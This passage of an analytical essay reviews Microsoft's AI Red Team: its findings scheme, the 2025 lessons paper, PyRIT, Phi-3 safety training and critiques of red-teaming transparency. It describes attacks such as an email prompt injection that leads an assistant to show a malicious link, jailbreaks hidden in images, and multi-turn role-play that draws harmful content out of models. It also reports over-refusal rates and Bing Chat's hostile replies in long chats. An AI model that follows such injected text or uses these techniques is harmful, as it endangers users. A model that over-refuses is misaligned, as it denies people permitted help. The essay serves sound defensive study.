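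The defence is weaker for this failure. Microsoft thought long chats went wrong often enough to justify shortening them for everyone, so the problem was probably not extremely rare. Holding a long conversation is also one of the first things a tester might try with a chatbot. A preview helps only if somebody reads the complaints. The tests in India were a kind of preview, and a tester there described the problem in writing, but the description apparently reached nobody who could act on it.

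A red team can also do its job well and still have a bad product released, because it reports faults and other people decide whether to release. Public sources don't show whether Microsoft's testers missed the hostile behaviour or found it and were overruled. Microsoft's April document and Scott's remark suggest they missed it, but the company had reason to prefer that explanation, since overlooking a fault is easier to forgive than ignoring it. The OpenAI warning and Kokotajlo's account suggest that some people knew of strange behaviour before the launch, though neither concerns what Microsoft's red teamers had reported. It is also possible that the testers reported rudeness, the engineers fixed it with a new metaprompt and checked the fix in short chats, and the rudeness came back in long ones.

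The remedy depends on which of these happened. If the testers missed the behaviour, they needed to test longer conversations and have a way to hear about complaints like Gupta's. If managers overruled them, neither better testing nor the five lessons would have helped, because Siva Kumar offers no advice on who should be able to delay a release. Microsoft has not published the testers' reports or the record of the release decision, which could settle the question.

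## What the team's later reports add

In January 2025 the AI Red Team published a fuller account of its work, co-written by Siva Kumar. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws on more than 80 operations between 2021 and October 2024, which covered over 100 products. According to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*, 45% of these were apps and features, 24% were models, 16% were plugins and 15% were copilots, Microsoft's name for AI assistants. About three-quarters of the targets were therefore applications or parts of them, which fits Siva Kumar's 2023 advice to test more than the model.

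Much of this experience was recent. The technology news site DIGIT reported that the team carried out 67 operations in 2024. If Microsoft counted operations the same way for both figures and the team worked at a steady pace that year, about 56 of the roughly 80 operations took place in the last ten months of the period. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) reports more than 100 operations in 2025.

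### How the team describes a finding

The team describes each finding under five headings: the system it tested, the actor it imitated, the techniques it used, the weakness those techniques exploited, and the impact. Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate this with an assistant that summarises a user's email. A scammer sends the user a message containing hidden instructions, and the assistant follows them and shows the user a malicious link. The scammer is the actor and the technique is prompt injection. The weakness is that language models often can't tell their developer's instructions from the text they are supposed to process. The impact depends on the link, which might steal data or install malware.

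Separating the weakness from the impact is useful because a developer who can't remove a weakness may still be able to limit its impact. Copilot Cowork, an agent that Microsoft released in 2026, can send email and manage a calendar. Microsoft writes that the agent flags suspected injections and requires the user's approval before it sends or changes anything, unless the user has already given permission. The approval step can prevent damage even when the model has followed an injected instruction.

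None of the five headings covers how often an attack works, and Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that testers may not know this. A product team therefore still needs measurement to judge how urgent a finding is.

### From five lessons to eight

Most of the eight lessons in the 2025 paper extend the five from 2023 or turn a remark in the earlier post into a separate lesson.

| Lesson in 2025 | Closest advice in 2023 |
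|---|---|
| Understand what the system can do and where people will use it | Test both the model and the application |
| Simple attacks often suffice | Look for security faults |
| Red teaming is not benchmarking | Measure risks as well as red-teaming them |
| Automation helps testers cover more risks | Repeat tests, with the help of automation |
| People remain necessary | Use experts from several fields |
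| Responsible-AI harms are common but hard to measure | Look for these harms, including among ordinary users |
| Language models worsen old security risks and add new ones | Look for both old and new security faults |
| The work is never complete | Keep testing, and use several safeguards |

The lesson on simple attacks is the sharpest change from the team's early years. Researchers had put much of their effort into attacks that compute gradients, which use a model's internal mathematics to show how each small change to an input would alter the output. These attacks need a lot of computing power and usually full access to the model. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that prompts written by people often work as well or better. One image-reading model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when the testers put the instructions in a picture.

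They don't give success rates for the two approaches, so their claim rests on the team's experience. An experiment by Chouldechova and colleagues gives it some support. They put 160 supposedly harmful questions to an older Llama model 50 times each, with the randomness turned up and no jailbreak. The model answered 83% of the questions at least once. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods reported 88% for the best of them on the same model. Repeating a question was clearly a strong attack, though the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the studies used different automated judges.

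The lesson on benchmarks is that red teamers can look for new kinds of harm, while a benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with the usual limits of measurement. For example, the team connected a language model to speech software to see whether the model could run a telephone scam by itself. Automated judges can recognise hate speech or explicit sexual content in a model's replies, but Bullwinkel and colleagues found them less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity, where the team has had to ask experts.

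The most ambitious argument, in the last lesson, is that no system is completely secure, so defenders should try to make an attack cost more than the attacker could gain. That works well against fraud, but it is less useful against someone who wants to cause harm for its own sake, and it doesn't help with failures that ordinary users set off. Yet Bullwinkel and colleagues consider harmful content "probably worse" when a user gets it by accident.

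They also expect programmers to largely contain prompt injection, as they have buffer overflows, a type of memory error that was a major problem in the early 2000s. This may be too hopeful. A program can prevent a buffer overflow by checking the length of its input, but there is no comparably simple check for whether a sentence is an instruction. Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model given untrusted text could produce any output.

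### Three of the team's cases

In one of the 2025 paper's five case studies, the team tested whether an image generator reproduced gender stereotypes. The testers wrote prompts about people in everyday situations, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without giving anyone's gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the images by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues call the weakness "model bias" and print four of the images, but they don't report the label counts.

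Fifty images are enough to detect a strong stereotype. If 45 of the 50 bosses were men, the 95% confidence interval for the generator's true share of male bosses would run from about 78% to 97%. If 28 were men, it would run from about 41% to 70%, so the generator might produce men and women equally often. Someone also has to decide whether the right share is half or the share of men among real bosses, and Bullwinkel and colleagues don't choose between them.

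Another case concerned a chatbot talking to a person in distress. The testers held long conversations with it, playing roles such as a user who had lost a loved one and a user who expressed an intention to self-harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the guidelines that the team was writing with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine, but not how the chatbot replied. The guidelines would give testers realistic scenarios, examples of acceptable and risky replies, and a ranking of possible harms by severity.

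This case fits awkwardly into the team's scheme. The technique is listed as role-playing, under "Defense Evasion", a term from MITRE's catalogue of hacking methods. That describes what the testers were doing, but a grieving user isn't role-playing or trying to evade anything. Although the scheme can record that an actor means no harm, its terms for what happens next still come from security.

The third case was the video-processing application, which used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program. An attacker could upload a malicious file that made the server request internal resources. The developers updated FFmpeg and isolated it from the network.

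This is the only one of the five cases for which Bullwinkel and colleagues report a fix. It was probably also the easiest to fix, since a secure version of FFmpeg already existed, whereas no image generator is known to be free of stereotypes.

The lack of other repairs also reflects how Microsoft divides the work. The AI Red Team only finds faults, and the product teams fix them. In its summary of the paper, Microsoft writes that the red team breaks the technology "so that others can build it back stronger". Testers who don't have to do the repairs have less reason to play down what they find. But this division also makes the team's reports a poor source for learning whether a finding led to any change.

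### PyRIT and the repair of the Phi-3 models

By 2024 the team had too many products to test entirely by hand. It built PyRIT, the Python Risk Identification Tool, and released it publicly that year. PyRIT can generate variations of a prompt, rewrite prompts in codes or as known jailbreaks, and send them to the system under test. It can also have one language model hold a conversation with another to try to draw out harmful content. Another model then scores the replies, which gives PyRIT a way to recognise failure in open-ended text that the team's earlier tool, Counterfit, lacked.

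The best-documented use of PyRIT is in *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024), which describes how Microsoft fixed safety problems in a family of small language models through what it called a "break-fix" cycle. Developers collected examples of safe behaviour, trained the models on them, ran standard safety tests, and passed the most promising versions to the AI Red Team to attack. The developers then used the results to prepare more training examples and repeated the cycle.

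The red team imitated two kinds of people. One simply asked for harmful content, and the other used common encodings and public jailbreaks. PyRIT automated much of this testing, and the testers checked its scores by hand and corrected any errors. Neither was an expert attacker, so the tests are little evidence of how well the models would have withstood one.

After several rounds, the models produced 75% fewer harmful replies on average to a set of the red team's prompts. These results are for small models from 2024, and the figure overstates the benefit of the process. Microsoft compared the finished models with versions that had no safety training, so any reasonable safety training would have achieved part of the reduction. The red team's findings had also guided the choice of training examples, so its prompts were an easier test for the finished models than new attacks would have been.

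The repairs also made the models refuse some safe prompts. In a test with 200 unsafe and 250 safe prompts, the 7-billion-parameter Phi-3 model refused 96.5% of the unsafe prompts and 26.4% of the safe ones. The 14-billion-parameter model refused 79% of the unsafe prompts and 12.4% of the safe ones. A Llama 3 model refused about as many of the unsafe prompts as the larger Phi-3 model (81.5%) but only 2.4% of the safe ones, so Microsoft understated the difference when it wrote that the Llama model "slightly outperforms" the larger Phi-3 model.

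Later that year the team tested a successor, Phi-3.5-MoE, in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. The cycle had made the simplest attacks much harder, and the model usually refused direct requests and resisted well-known jailbreaks in all four languages. But when testers drew it into role-play over several messages, it produced sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in every language.

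In 2026, SecurityBrief reported on RAMPART, a Microsoft system that turns red-team findings into repeatable tests.

### "Security theater" and the missing numbers

Microsoft chose the five cases, and Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report how many operations found serious faults, how many of those faults the product teams fixed, or how often a finding delayed a release. This makes some of their broader claims hard to assess. For instance, they write that they have seen responsible-AI harms more often as companies build models into more products, but the team was also looking for these harms more often over the same years.

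Feffer, Sinha and colleagues had criticised the whole field for this kind of vagueness a year earlier, in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024). They examined six red-teaming exercises, including the one on Bing Chat, and surveyed the research literature. The organisations had different goals, often as broad as finding "harmful" behaviour, and followed no common standard for reporting results. Testers with little time tended to repeat attacks that worked easily, leaving other risks unexamined. Only three of the six exercises, not including Microsoft's, led to published examples of harmful output.

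Feffer and colleagues concluded that presenting red teaming as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater", meaning precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. They objected that the public, and the governments that were starting to rely on red teaming, couldn't tell whether companies were using it effectively. They accepted that companies might be doing so in private, and they didn't argue that the practice is useless.

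Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge "a healthy dose of skepticism" about red teaming and offer their experience as a partial reply. They agree with the critics on the main point, calling it unrealistic to expect technical advances alone to guarantee safety, and they want regulation as well. Their scheme for describing findings is a step towards a common standard, and their five examples are of some use.

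Bullwinkel and colleagues' reply is weaker on disclosure. Feffer and colleagues had proposed that anyone who runs a red-teaming exercise answer questions about how much risk the organisation would accept, what resources the testers had, who is responsible for the repairs and how anyone will check that the repairs work. For their five cases, Bullwinkel and colleagues answer only the question about responsibility.

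Attack success rates are already hard to interpret, and an average over 100 unlike products would be even harder. That is a respectable reason not to publish an overall failure rate. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that people often compare attack success rates that measure different things. In one study they examined, a new attack succeeded 89% of the time and an established one 31%, but the researchers had given the new attack 392 tries at each question and counted its best result, while the established one got a single try. With 392 tries, even a very weak attack would usually succeed at least once. Microsoft acknowledges "significant validity gaps" in common red-teaming metrics in its 2026 transparency report.

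That reasoning doesn't apply to repairs. Microsoft could publish the number of serious faults the red team reported and the share that product teams fixed before release, without comparing attacks or revealing how they worked. Someone would have to decide which faults are serious, but security teams make that decision routinely.

Microsoft sometimes withholds even simple counts. In the 2026 report, it describes a manual review of more than 2,000 pictures from its image generator MAI-Image-2 and writes that "only a very small number" were potentially harmful. It does not give the number, although doing so would not have helped an attacker.

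### What Microsoft means by "independent"

If a company doesn't publish its results, outsiders have to rely more on who did the testing. In the 2023 post, Siva Kumar cites a promise by Brad Smith that all high-risk AI systems would go through "independent red teaming before deployment". Smith had announced Microsoft's promises on 21 July 2023 in *Our commitments to advance safe, secure, and trustworthy AI*, alongside voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated with AI companies.

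A separate Microsoft document (2023) gives the exact wording, which is narrower than a reader of the post might assume. For high-risk systems, the company promised testers who were "independent of the product teams building those systems", but who could still be Microsoft employees. It promised outside experts only for new and highly capable models that it trained itself. For OpenAI's models, which Microsoft sold through its cloud service, it promised to refer customers to whatever test results OpenAI published.

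Microsoft's own team could therefore satisfy the promise on high-risk systems. That October, Microsoft's *Progress with our AI commitments* (2023) described the AI Red Team as "independent of our product-building teams" and counted its work towards the promise. This independence is useful because it protects testers from the people whose product they are criticising, and Microsoft noted that financial companies use a similar arrangement. But senior executives who want the product released could still put pressure on the testers, since they all work for the same company.

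Outsiders also can't easily check whether Microsoft has kept the promise. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* states that its reviews and red teaming in 2024 covered every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI service and every Phi model, but the promise also covered high-risk applications. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release, while the AI Red Team carries out a little over 100 operations a year. These figures are consistent with the promise if few of the products were high-risk, but Microsoft doesn't publish how many were.

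Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on the commitments negotiated in 2023. The average score was 53%, and Microsoft was among the six companies that scored at least 60%. The researchers used only what the companies had published, because nobody had set up a way to monitor compliance. A company could therefore lose points for work it had done but not disclosed, and the researchers could not test whether the published accounts were accurate.

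By 2026 Microsoft was using more outside help. It reports working over the previous year with ten firms that specialise in general AI risks and red teaming, and with eight firms and government institutes with expertise in severe risks such as biological, chemical and cyber weapons. It has signed testing agreements with CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain.

In July 2026 the AI Red Team added the External Red Team Alliance. Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* says that no internal team can supply all the languages, regional knowledge and technical specialities that testing now requires. It describes outside expertise as "no longer supplemental" and in many cases essential. This position goes well beyond the 2023 pledge, which required outside testers only for certain models.

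Microsoft's own record contains evidence for the new position. The company's 2026 transparency report describes how outside researchers discovered that an attacker could use Copilot to open files without leaving the usual entry in a customer's audit log. Microsoft searched more than 90 million security records, found no sign that anyone had exploited the fault, and corrected it.

So far, though, the alliance consists mainly of gifts to 18 university laboratories on six continents. The gifts come without conditions, so the researchers can choose their own questions and don't have to test Microsoft products. Testing is the job of the alliance's second part, a network of specialists who will join the red team's operations. Microsoft was still building that network when it made the announcement, and it hasn't said whether the specialists will be able to publish what they find.
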